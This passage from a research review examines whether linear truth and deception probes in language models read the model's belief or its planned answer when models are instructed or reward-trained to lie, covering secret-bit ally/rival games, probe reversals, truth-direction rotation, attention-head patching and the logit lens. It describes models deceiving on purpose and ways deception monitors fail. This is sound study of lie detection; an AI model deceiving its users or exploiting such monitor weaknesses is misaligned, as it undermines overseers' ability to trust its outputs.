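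They fitted probes in Alice's contexts and tested them in Bob's. They also spotted the ambiguity in advance, noting that such a fit could be searching either for the correct answer or for "what the model will output". For the most part, the frozen probes kept tracking the correct answer. To say by how much, Mallen and colleagues used the formula

share of gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

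The ceiling comes from a probe fitted with correct labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor comes from a probe fitted with Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. The best method runs each question once with each possible answer attached and fits a logistic regression to both activations together. It recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. In a harder test, fitted on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Ordinary logistic regression on the last token of the prompt recovered 81% in the first test and 68% in the second.

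In middle layers, the probes' readouts usually matched the correct answer whatever the model went on to output, but in later layers they sometimes matched the output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's margin over 0.5 reached 95% of its maximum, measured on held-out data from the contexts it was trained on. A researcher who chose the layer with the highest accuracy in honest contexts could easily choose a late layer where the readout reverses.

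So the readout didn't reverse at middle layers in these models, and none of the three explanations of a reversed readout applies there. It is less clear whether the probes were reading the model's belief. For arithmetic, it would be natural for the model to represent the truth, because the easiest way to get Bob's answer may be to work out the right sum first. But on the hemisphere questions, the model needs only longitude to answer as Bob, and the best method still recovered 91% of the gap. The truth was readable even though the answer didn't depend on it, which makes it less belief-like by Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion.

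Probes fitted to Bob's labels in Bob's contexts also tended to keep tracking his labels in Alice's contexts. These models seem to represent both Alice's and Bob's answers at once, and they learned both from fine-tuning. A probe that outputs "true" in Bob's context may be detecting what Alice would answer, and I would want more evidence before calling that the model's own view.

### An ally, a rival and a secret bit

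Jayabahu studies the late-layer reversals in experiments with the ally and rival game. The secret bit might be the value of an access flag. In the main version, the speaker who asks for the bit also supplies a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with one letter. The letters and their meanings change on every trial.

The code prevents a simple shortcut. If the model answered with the digit itself, a probe fitted on ally trials could succeed by detecting that the next token will be "1". With random letters, a flag of 1 calls for K on one trial and some other letter on the next, so the next token no longer matches the truth. The meaning of the answer still matches the truth on every ally trial, and only mixed fitting separates the two.

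Some of the models learned to lie through reinforcement learning, and others were just instructed to in the prompt. The reward was +1 for telling an ally the truth and +1.5 for lying to a rival, with a penalty of 1 or 2 points for lying to an ally or telling a rival the truth. Jayabahu collected 1,000 games per run and fitted probes at the last position before the answer, using either ally games alone or both ally and rival games. The AUROCs below measure how well the final-layer probes identify the truth in held-out rival games.

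| Model | Source of the lying | Share of rivals lied to | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed-fit probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, three runs | Reward | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |

The standard deviation across the three Gemma runs was 0.005. The ally-fitted probe's result here does not prove that the model has lost or hidden the truth, although it seems to, because another linear probe on the same activations ranks every rival game correctly.

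In the rewarded Gemma model, the mixed-fit probe reached 1.000 by layer 4 of 42 and stayed there. The ally-fitted probe also worked up to the middle of the model, but in one run it fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. Mallen and colleagues saw a milder form of this pattern. It fits the idea that late layers add a strong answer component to an existing truth component.

Something similar happened during training. In three Llama runs, the final-layer readout stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to more than 90% of rivals, then collapsed towards 0. The truth remained decodable from the middle layers throughout, with an AUROC of at least 0.86.

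Jayabahu also examined whether rewarded lying hides the truth more than instructed lying does. In eight pairs from model families other than Llama, where the rewarded and instructed versions both played the game perfectly, the ally-fitted readout was 0.000 for both. The readouts differed in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 under an instruction, but the instructed model lied to only 73.5% of rivals.

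The mixed fit used 700 games and the ally fit about 350. Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers, so we can't say how much of the improvement comes from separating the labels. The records also lack the mixed-fit probe's scores on held-out ally games. Those scores would have been useful because an ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed would do almost as well on rivals. However, the angle between the two fitted directions shows that they aren't one direction with opposite signs.

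### Two perfect probes that disagree

Jayabahu found a clear case where two probes fitted on honest data behave differently elsewhere, so aliasing is more than a theoretical worry.

The experiment used Llama-3.1-8B, the version of the game without letter codes, and 15 instructions to deceive rivals. The instructions ranged from a hint that revealing the value may be unwise to a demand to lie on every rival request. Jayabahu fitted one probe on the ally games under a reference instruction and kept it frozen for the other 14. For comparison, Jayabahu also refitted a probe on the ally games under each instruction. Neither kind of probe was fitted on rival games.

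On rival games, the frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000, while the refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The refitted probes' results alone would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of the truth. The gap was largest under one instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both had classified the held-out ally games under that instruction with 100% accuracy.

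In that case the activations contained one direction that tracked the truth and another that tracked the prescribed answer, and fitting on honest data gave no reason to prefer one over the other. The reversal resulted from which one the fit had picked. Similar behaviour didn't guarantee similar readouts. The model lied at almost the same rate under two of the instructions, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

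Freezing the probe is not always the right choice, because a frozen probe can also fail. When Jayabahu applied mixed-fit probes from the original game to a variant in which the model has to work out the bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new variant reached 1.000. Reporting results from both frozen and refitted probes is safer, because a difference between them shows that the choice of fit matters.

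### A bit the model has to work out

The most serious limitation of the main result is that the prompt states the secret bit. The mixed-fit probe may be detecting a copy of "the flag is 1" that attention carried forward from the prompt. A model could keep that copy whatever it went on to "believe", so the probe's success rules out little about belief. The Tokyo sentence provides no such answer to copy, because the model has to supply the geography itself.

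The variant with an inferred bit partly addresses this. A prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items and queue Q holds 21, and that the overflow bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. The rule says "more" in some prompts and "fewer" in others, so a linear probe can't get the bit by adding a feature for which queue is longer to a feature for which rule applies.

For an instructed Gemma-2-9B model, the mixed-fit probe was at chance up to layer 16 and rose to 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay counts against simple copying, especially since both ingredients, the longer queue and the rule, were already perfectly decodable at layers 8 and 16. Jayabahu also fitted a probe on two of the four story templates and tested it on the other two without refitting. From layer 28 onwards, it recovered the bit with AUROCs between 0.93 and 0.98.

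This is better evidence that the model computes the bit and keeps it available while it prepares a false answer. But the models were much less reliable here. In one run, Gemma lied to 54.5% of rivals and gave allies the right answer only 73.3% of the time, and the probe fitted on allies fell only to 0.374. Reinforcement learning failed in all three attempts to train a model to lie about an inferred bit. So only the games that state the bit produced both a near-zero readout and perfect recovery.

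### The better readout was the weaker lever

A probe can recover a fact that the model never uses. Jayabahu tested for this by steering the model (adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activation) and checking whether its answers changed.

The mixed-fit direction read the truth better than the ally-fitted direction but had less influence on the answer. At layer 32 of the instructed Gemma model, steering along the ally-fitted direction moved the share of truthful answers among rival games with a true bit of 1 from 16.1% at one end of the dose range to 92.9% at the other. Steering along the mixed-fit direction moved that share only between 36.5% and 52.4%. In the Gemma model trained by reward, steering along the mixed-fit direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even at doses larger than the typical length of the activation.

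That is roughly what the separate-answer explanation predicts. A probe fitted on ally prompts picks up part of the answer component, so steering along the probe's direction also shifts the answer. The sign of the smaller effect fits this explanation too. If the model still had to combine the bit with the speaker's role after layer 32, pushing the represented bit towards 1 should have made it answer 0 to a rival more often. Instead, it became more likely to answer 1. The model may already have computed its answer by layer 32, in which case changing the represented bit there would not affect the answer.

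The experiment can't confirm this reading. Each run applied the same push to every game, so the results can't distinguish a general bias towards answering 1 from a change in a truth variable that the model uses. Jayabahu also tried removing the mixed-fit direction, and behaviour stayed the same. But a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly from what was left, so the unchanged behaviour doesn't show whether the model uses the bit.

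### One probe per prompt

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, used statements closer to those most truth probes deal with, including the Tokyo sentence. They told models either to be honest and assess a statement correctly or to be dishonest and assess it incorrectly, and used a neutral prompt for comparison. Probes fitted at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B predicted the instructed answer with high accuracy under all three prompts, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma.

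They say that the models they tested "readily follow deceptive instructions", but their figures vary widely. The table gives the percentage of answers that were factually correct, so a fully compliant model would score near 0 under the lying prompt.

| Model | Honest prompt, simple statements | Lying prompt, simple statements | Lying prompt, statements with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1 | 10.3 | 32.4 |
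| Gemma-2-9B | 97.9 | 15.9 | 44.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.0 | 49.4 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.6 | 59.8 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.5 | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.1 | 78.6 | 85.5 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 96.1 | 92.2 | 61.5 |

Mistral mostly did not follow the instruction to answer incorrectly on simple statements. Gemma-2-2B scored almost exactly 50% on number comparisons and on both sets of more varied claims, the same score a model would get on balanced data by always giving the same answer. It was sensible to choose the two most compliant models for probing, but even they often did not follow the instruction on harder material. Gemma-2-9B still answered correctly about 43% of the time on the varied claims.

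Long and colleagues infer from the probe results that "the model's factual signal is preserved" under the lying prompt. They argue that a single boundary in a middle layer predicts the instructed answer under all three prompts, so the lie must come from later changes in which word the model selects.

The experiment doesn't support this. It used a separate probe for each prompt, so each layer had three boundaries rather than one. A single boundary wouldn't have supported the claim either. The instructed answer for the Tokyo sentence is TRUE under the honest prompt and FALSE under the lying one, so a probe that predicts that answer under both prompts is reading the answer. In the invented example, the second component predicts the instructed answer perfectly. It is positive for Tokyo under the honest prompt and negative under the lying prompt on all three explanations, including the one where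 the model has changed its belief.

The probe fitted only under the lying prompt doesn't rescue the claim, because it has the usual weakness of a refitted probe.

Llama answered about 10% of the simple statements truthfully despite being told not to. The instructed answer and the actual answer differ on these trials, so they could have helped show whether a probe was just reading the coming output. If a probe trained to predict the instructed answer stayed accurate on them, it would have to be using something else. A more direct test would be to train a probe under the honest prompt and apply it unchanged to the other prompts, or to fit one probe across all the prompts, using truth labels in both cases. Long and colleagues also measured how sparse features of the activations shift between prompts, but they ran no interventions, and they acknowledge that their probes can't prove the late-stage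 account.

### How much depends on the prompts used for fitting

Many deception probes use a different label. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to tell whether a prompt had asked the model to pretend to be honest or to pretend to be deceptive. They put the same factual statement after both prompts and ignored its last five tokens, so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. A high score means "deceptive", so these probes aren't truth readouts, but they raise the same question about what a fitted direction measures.

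Researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different prompt pairs, factual datasets, layers and token positions, and tested them all on the same data. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while layer explained 2.7%, factual dataset 2.5% and token position 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. Since the model and the test data stayed the same, these differences come from the fitted probes and not from any change in the model.

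One of the test sets came from the MASK benchmark, which pressures models to lie about facts they know. A probe fitted with the standard prompt pair scored 0.374 on it, worse than chance. A probe fitted with a pair about being dishonest under pressure scored 0.697 on the same responses. Changing the prompt pair was enough to correct the ranking, so the low score alone is weak evidence that the model represents deception in reverse. Natarajan and colleagues chose the better pair for each dataset after seeing the results, so 0.697 is closer to an upper limit than to the score an operator should expect.

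Natarajan and colleagues also describe a case in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may respond when a role calls for lying, whether or not the model lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about its own probes, which detected that the model had been given a deceptive prompt but not whether it had followed through and deceived.

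Jayabahu gives a formula for how far apart "the prompt asked for a lie" and "the model lied" are as labels. With equal numbers of honest and deceptive prompts, and counting only cases where the deceptive prompt really calls for a lie, they agree at a rate of

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is how often the model lies under that prompt. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 11.8% and 68.8%, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials. When a model obeys perfectly, they agree on all of them, and no amount of data of that kind can show which one a probe has learned.

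When a model sometimes disobeys an instruction to deceive, researchers can check whether a probe detects lying. Jayabahu fitted probes on four wordings of the honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on a fifth, holding out each of the five in turn. The test used only rival games under the deceptive instruction. If the probes detected lying, they should have scored the games where the model lied above those where it told the truth. Only two of the held-out wordings produced enough games of both kinds to compare. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other.

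## Measuring whether the truth direction has turned

Researchers can compute the truth direction separately in each context and measure the angle between the two, instead of checking whether a frozen probe still ranks statements correctly. The rotated-direction and separate-answer explanations both predict large angles, and when there are only two contexts and two possible answers, the angle can't be used to tell them apart.

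The usual procedure is to run the same statements under an honest and a lying prompt and record activations at the same layer and position. Difference in means then gives one direction per prompt, d_H for the honest one and d_L for the lying one, and the cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (d_H · d_L) / (|d_H| |d_L|).

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. The labels match the truth in both contexts.

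The cosine estimates how far the truth direction has turned, which AUROC doesn't. A negative cosine means a turn of more than 90 degrees, which is also what reverses a frozen difference-in-means probe, as in the invented example where the Tokyo sentence's score fell from +5 to −3. A negative cosine therefore doesn't independently confirm that the readout has reversed.

### Negation and the two-part truth direction

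Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, worked out this geometry for negated statements. They read LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, at the last token of statements on six topics and of the same statements with "not" inserted. They approximated each activation as

h = μ + τ t_G + τ q t_P,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and q is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. (They write p for polarity, but p already stands for the instruction here.) They found t_G and t_P by least squares.

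According to this equation, true and false affirmative statements separate along t_G + t_P, and negated ones separate along t_G − t_P. The general part, t_G, points from false to true in both cases. The polarity part, t_P, does so only when the statements are affirmative, and points the opposite way when they contain "not". The product τq is +1 for both "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is not in Japan", so t_P behaves like the early-layer signal that a city and a country belong together.

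Scores along t_G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Scores along t_P had an AUROC near 1 on affirmative statements and near 0 on negated ones. After averaging away variation unrelated to truth, Bürger and colleagues found that two dimensions explained more than 60% of the remaining variance, and that adding "and" statements, "or" statements and German translations didn't reveal a significant third dimension. In the raw activations, the same two dimensions account for only about 10% of the variance. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

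Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found a cosine of −0.415 between the affirmative and negated truth directions in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction scored an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where the general direction, t_G, scored 0.954. Vicidomini concludes that the truth direction "genuinely rotates with polarity", but the results also fit a description with two components, t_G and t_P, which the same analysis builds from the sum and difference of the affirmative and negated directions.

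The relative sizes of the two parts also change with depth. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each part explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explains about 0.38 and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explains about 0.33, and by the middle layers t_G dominates while t_P fades. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths and the two parts are at right angles, the cosine between the affirmative and negated directions rises from about −0.6 at layer 7 to 0 at layer 12 and then becomes positive. This would look like a rotation to anyone who measured only the angle, but the change in relative size is enough to produce it. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace at layer 12 reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing.

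Bürger and colleagues also tested t_G on lies. They gave the model role-play scenarios with and without an incentive to lie, such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and read its activations at the last token of its reply. Scores along t_G separated 49 clear lies from 55 clearly truthful replies with an AUROC of about 1.00. A logistic regression direction fitted on the same plain statements reached about 0.86. So at this layer and position, a direction fitted on plain statements kept its sign when the model lied. The scores may partly reflect the incentive, which is hard to rule out because the model gave only six honest replies when it had a reason to lie.

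### How low is a low cosine?

Truth directions from different honest tasks often have cosines of 0.2 or less. A cosine of 0.2 is still a strong similarity compared with that of two random directions, which in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probe directions from different tasks were roughly at right angles, and that no combination of the other tasks' probes recovered the target task's direction. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions from three sets of questions in five models. All the cosines were 0.31 or lower, and most were below 0.17.

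A lying prompt that also changes the format of the task could therefore bring the cosine close to 0 for reasons unrelated to lying. To check for this, researchers need a second honest prompt that differs from the first about as much as the lying prompt does.

Noise has a similar effect. Suppose two directions computed from separate halves of the honest data have a cosine of only 0.8, and so do two computed from separate halves of the lying data. If the underlying honest and lying directions are exactly opposite, estimates from samples of that size will have a cosine of about −0.8 rather than −1, so a measured −0.8 would be as low as the data allow.

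The plain cosine also treats all directions in activation space alike, although activations vary much more along some than along others. Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine, which accounts for this variation, and found that it predicted with an R² of at least 0.95 how well a probe transferred to another domain. So the plain cosine is not the best guide to whether a probe will transfer. Still, neither random noise nor an unrelated change of task should consistently push it well below zero.

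### From nearly parallel to nearly opposite

*Representations in Motion*, by Yang, Chan and colleagues, reports cosines well below zero between the truth directions found under honest and lying prompts. Working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they used true and false statements and trivia questions to compute a direction at every layer, under one honest prompt and under each of 156 prompts that told the model to lie. The honest and lying directions were nearly parallel in early layers. They began to separate at about layer 9, passed through a right angle, and ended up nearly opposite.

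The two directions would start out parallel, with high early cosines, even if the model did not yet represent which statements were true. The same statements appear under both prompts, so any accidental difference between the true and false sets, such as more long city names in one, affects both directions.

Yang, Chan and colleagues summarised each prompt by the largest drop in cosine from any layer in the first half of the model to any layer in the second half. The maximum possible drop is 2, when the directions go from identical to opposite. They excluded trials where the model didn't follow the instruction, and estimated p-values by shuffling the truth labels 10,000 times and recomputing the drop each time.

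| Task | Prompts | Average largest drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 148 | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 97 | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Taking another person's viewpoint | 20 | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Hallucination (control) | 20 | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The lying result is solid for Llama. An early cosine can't exceed 1, so an average drop of 1.447 means the lowest late cosine averaged −0.447 or less, which corresponds to a turn of at least 117 degrees. The pattern was noisier in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which followed the lying prompts less reliably.

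The sycophancy result is much less clear. Its p-value of 0.632 means that shuffled labels produced a drop at least as large about 63% of the time. This doesn't prove the turn was due to chance, because shuffling may not remove a real reversal. One shuffled group will, by chance, contain slightly more true statements than the other. If the model's answers reverse, the resulting difference between the groups can point in opposite directions under the honest and sycophantic prompts.

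In the sycophancy prompts, the user is always wrong, saying "I believe the statement is True" after every false statement and the opposite after every true one. The direction computed at any later token may therefore partly reflect the user's words.

In the viewpoint task, Alice and Bob sit facing each other across a table with a plant on Alice's left. The model must say whether the plant is on the left or the right, first from Alice's point of view and then from Bob's. The direction that separates left from right turned almost as much as the truth direction did under lying prompts. It would be odd to say that the model's belief about the plant's location changed, so a turn this large doesn't require a revised belief. But the answer also changes from left to right, so the task doesn't show whether the direction turned or the model added a separate answer.

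For the hallucination control, Yang, Chan and colleagues compared questions the model answered correctly at least 8 times out of 10 with questions it answered incorrectly at least that often. They expected no rotation. True and false statements separated poorly on the second set, in curved patterns that no single direction captures well, and the researchers say the cosine means less there. Even so, the drop was statistically significant. The two sets also contain different questions, so the comparison lacks the shared content that keeps early cosines high in the lying task. I would treat it as weak evidence that wrong answers can occur without a turn.

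They also tried prompts that never mention lying. In one, the model plays a Volkswagen salesman, and a customer asks whether the company's rigged emissions test was an accident. The directions turned across layers in these settings too.

### Patching the heads behind the turn

To find out what produces the rotation, Yang, Chan and colleagues patched attention heads, the units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model on an honest prompt, replaced a head's activation with its average activation from the lying run, and measured how much the model's preference between TRUE and FALSE changed. They did this for 20 lying prompts, with up to 100 examples each.

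Most heads had almost no effect, and the few that mattered were mainly in layers 13 to 15. The researchers also patched the most influential heads together, up to 30 at a time. As they added heads, the rotation and the change in the answer both grew, and a handful of heads produced most of the change in the answer. Patching the same number of randomly chosen heads had almost no effect on the rotation or the answer.

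Yang, Chan and colleagues say their results suggest "some common cause" of the rotation and the lie, but don't directly establish that the rotation causes the lie.

The design of the patch suggests what that cause might be. The inserted activation is an average. If it covers true and false statements equally, anything specific to one statement's truth or answer cancels out, leaving mostly the information that the prompt calls for a lie, which is the instruction variable p. A later layer could use p to reverse s or to turn the direction that encodes b, and the patch would have the same effect either way.

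### When the prompt adds information

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied prompts that give the model a passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis. They tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they wrote four prompts, telling the model to support or refute the statement, with and without the passage. They took the activation just before the first word of each completion and subtracted the activation for the factually false completion from the activation for the true one. They call the difference a truth vector.

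They measured the angle θ between the vectors with and without the passage, averaged over statements. They also measured the relative magnitude, which is the squared length with the passage divided by the squared length without it.

The angle between the vectors was close to 90 degrees in early layers, shrank in the middle layers, and then either levelled off or grew again. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it began to fall around layer 9 and reached its minimum near layer 15. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, a contradicting passage turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did, depending on the type of random text.

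The relative magnitude was usually above 1. In Llama's last layer, it was 1.34 for agreeing passages and 1.20 for contradicting ones. In Mistral-Nemo-12B's last layer, the figures were 1.02 and 0.98.

The larger angles for contradicting passages are hard to defend as evidence of belief revision, because Adarsh and colleagues compute their vector by subtracting one run from another on the same statement. Whatever the model believes about that statement is presumably the same in both runs and cancels out. This leaves the difference between being told to support the statement and being told to refute it, along with the answer that follows.

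The truth label only determines which run to subtract from the other. Changing it would reverse both the vector with the passage and the vector without it, so the angle between them would stay the same. Adarsh and colleagues would therefore have obtained the same values of θ with randomly assigned truth labels. The angle measures how a passage changes the model's representation of the instruction and the answer it is about to give. Adding a truth direction to the activations flipped the output in almost all cases for three of the four models, but adding a direction that represents the answer should also do this.

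The difference in method probably also explains the disagreement about early layers. Yang, Chan and colleagues average over many statements before comparing directions, and find them nearly parallel. Adarsh and colleagues compare vectors for one statement at a time, at a point where the early layers may not yet hold much information about the answer.

### A growing answer component looks like a turn

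Suppose the separate-answer equation, h = bu + sv, is correct, with u and v fixed and at right angles. True and false statements then separate along u + v under the honest prompt, where s = b, and along u − v under the lying prompt, where s = −b.

The dot product of these two directions is

(u + v) · (u − v) = |u|² − |v|².

Because u and v are at right angles, both directions have the same squared length, |u|² + |v|². The cosine is therefore

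cos θ = (|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²).

| Length of u (belief) | Length of v (answer) | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 37° |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 90° |
| 1 | 3 | −0.8 | 143° |

The rows can be read as successive layers. In the first layer, the model has retrieved the fact but barely begun to prepare its answer, and by the last, the answer dominates. The truth directions computed under the two prompts would start close together, pass through a right angle and end up nearly opposite, even though u and v never change direction. Yang, Chan and colleagues report the same sequence of angles.

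If u and v are not at right angles, the cosine's denominator changes but its numerator doesn't, so its sign still depends only on which of the two is longer. Assuming right angles, a cosine of −0.447 in the late layers for Llama's lying prompts would require an answer component about 1.6 times as long as the belief component. That seems quite plausible, since the model is about to produce the answer in those layers.

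The lengths of the directions provide some information that the cosine omits. If u stayed at 3 while v grew from 1 to 9, the cosine would fall from 0.8 to −0.8 and both directions would become three times as long, whereas a direction that merely turned would keep its length. But activations tend to grow through the layers for other reasons, so a researcher would have to compare the growth of these directions with the growth of directions unrelated to truth.

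### Any turn can be written as a sum

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose that the rotated-direction explanation is correct and that the model encodes b along d_H under the honest prompt and along d_L under the lying one. Define

u = (d_H + d_L) / 2 and v = (d_H − d_L) / 2.

Then d_H = u + v and d_L = u − v. Moreover,

u · v = (|d_H|² − |d_L|²) / 4,

so whenever d_H and d_L have the same length, u and v are at right angles. For example, let the direction turn by exactly 90 degrees, from (2, 1) to (−1, 2). Then u is (0.5, 1.5) and v is (1.5, −0.5). Adding them gives the honest direction, and subtracting v from u gives the lying one. A real rotation has become a fixed belief component and a fixed answer component.

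This is more than a coincidence between averages. With two answers and full compliance, s = pb, so

bu + sv = bu + pbv = b(u + pv).

The left side is the separate-answer equation, and the right side is the rotated-direction equation with w = u + pv. The two equations give the same activation for every statement under both prompts. So a researcher can't tell them apart using any probe, angle or plot computed from these activations, however many statements they add.

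A successful mixed-fit probe is therefore consistent with both explanations. If d_H and d_L have equal length and are not exactly opposite, their average separates true from false in both contexts, but the model may not use that average. Ying and colleagues suggest that general truth directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones, and that only the domain-specific ones influence the output.

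Breaking the activation into features doesn't avoid the problem. Long and colleagues found a few sparse features whose polarity flipped under deceptive instructions. Under the equations, these features could correspond to v and the stable features to u, but the same data could also describe one direction whose components change unevenly.

The revised-belief explanation does make a distinct prediction, that the underlying cosine will be 1 or −1. If every truth-related part of the activation follows b, reversing b on all items gives −1, and reversing it on only some items shortens the direction, with or without flipping it. If the cosine falls between 1 and −1 by more than noise can explain, some trace of the original truth value behaved differently from the rest of the truth-related activation. That trace might be an unchanged belief, or a stored copy of the fact that the model no longer relies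 on.

### What can break the tie

The equivalence depends on having two contexts, two answers and s = pb on every trial. Experiments can relax each of these conditions.

With more contexts, the separate-answer explanation has to fit all of them with the same u and v. In the earlier example, the honest direction is (1, 2) and the lying direction is (1, −2). Suppose we add a context where the model reads the statement but doesn't prepare an answer. Then s is 0, so under this explanation the direction should be u, or (1, 0), which is midway between the other two and less than half as long. If the direction instead rotated without changing length, its length would still be √5.

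*Truth is Universal* includes a case like this. True and false number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", separate along t_G but not along t_P, as if q were 0. Bürger and colleagues give this as their reason for describing the subspace with t_G and t_P rather than with one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones.

Researchers could run a similar test on the 156 lying prompts by comparing the lying directions with each other as well as with the honest one. If u and v are fixed, all of these directions should fall in one plane and differ only in the strength of each component. Directions further outside that plane than noise and differences in wording can explain would count against the simple form of the separate-answer explanation. Finding them all in the plane wouldn't prove that explanation, since a single rotation triggered by any request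 to lie would also give every lying prompt the same direction.

Questions with more than two possible answers are better still. A lying model asked which country Tokyo is in might answer China on one trial and Kenya on another. The instruction and the true country are the same on both trials, so a direction that depends only on them should encode Tokyo's location the same way each time. A separate answer component should differ between the two trials, and on each it should resemble the activation on other trials with the same answer. Researchers could then estimate the belief component by holding the true country fixed and varying the lie, and the answer component by holding the lie fixed and varying the true country.

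Randomised answer codes, like the letters in Jayabahu's game, rule out only the next token as the source of a reversal. Revealing the code after the position where the probe reads is stricter, because the activation there can't contain a letter the model hasn't been given. But the model can still prepare the meaning "false" before the code appears, so a reversal could reflect the answer it is about to give rather than a change in its belief.

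Interventions give stronger evidence because they change one component while leaving the other alone. If v carries a separate answer, replacing the activation's v component with the v component from a run that gives the opposite answer should change the output without changing the readout along u.

### Lies that fail

Failed lies already violate s = pb, because p is −1 but s equals b. For them, the separate-answer equation gives h = b(u + v), so their truth direction should match the honest one. If instead the instruction turns the direction, the direction should also be turned on failed lies, because the instruction is the same as in successful lies.

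This comparison works only if the model noticed and understood the instruction but failed at a later step. A model that overlooked or misread the instruction would process the statement much as it does under an honest prompt. Its internal version of p would still be +1, and both explanations would predict that the truth direction does not turn.

| Where the lie fails | Separate answer predicts | Rotated direction predicts |
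|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't take up the instruction | Honest direction | Honest direction |
| The model takes it up but doesn't reverse its answer | Honest direction | Turned direction |

Even the second row's predictions hold only if the instruction alone controls the rotation. If the rotation produces the false answer, the model would fail to lie whenever the direction failed to rotate, and both explanations would again predict the honest direction.

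Yang, Chan and colleagues report an average drop of 1.030 across the only 6 prompts where the lie failed, and 1.448 across the 150 where it succeeded. Neither explanation predicts a value in between, but a mixture of the two kinds of failure could produce one. Noise could too, because the measure is the largest drop among many pairs of layers, and even the hallucination control reached 0.881.

Their analysis of individual trials partly tests whether the model took up the instruction to lie. Along the direction that separates honest runs from successful lies, failed lies grouped with the successful ones, so the request to lie did change the activations. But honest and lying prompts contain different words, and this direction may reflect the wording rather than an intention to answer falsely. A better test would compare failed and successful lies under the same prompt, using a measure of the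 instruction that also works on lying prompts with different wording.

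## Decoding the answer layer by layer

The probes and angles in the previous sections depend on labels supplied by researchers, but every language model also contains its own decoder, the output matrix. By applying this matrix to earlier layers, researchers can estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped there. Several studies have found the correct answer in the middle layers of models that then output a wrong one. This pattern fits all three explanations, so it doesn't show that these models still believe the truth.

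### The logit lens

This method, called the logit lens, requires no training. A researcher runs a prompt through the model and takes the activation h_ℓ after layer ℓ, usually at the last token before the answer. The remaining steps copy what the model does after its last layer. They rescale the activation with the model's final normalization and multiply it by the output matrix W_U:

logits_ℓ = W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ).

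This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability. If we consider only TRUE and FALSE, the probability of TRUE is σ(logit of TRUE − logit of FALSE). Here are invented probabilities of TRUE for the Tokyo sentence in two models, A and B, which behave identically under the honest prompt.

| Layer | Honest prompt, both models | Lying prompt, model A | Lying prompt, model B |
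|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Both models output FALSE when told to lie. In model A, the correct answer appears at layer 16 before the wrong one replaces it, while the correct answer never appears in model B.

### What each explanation predicts

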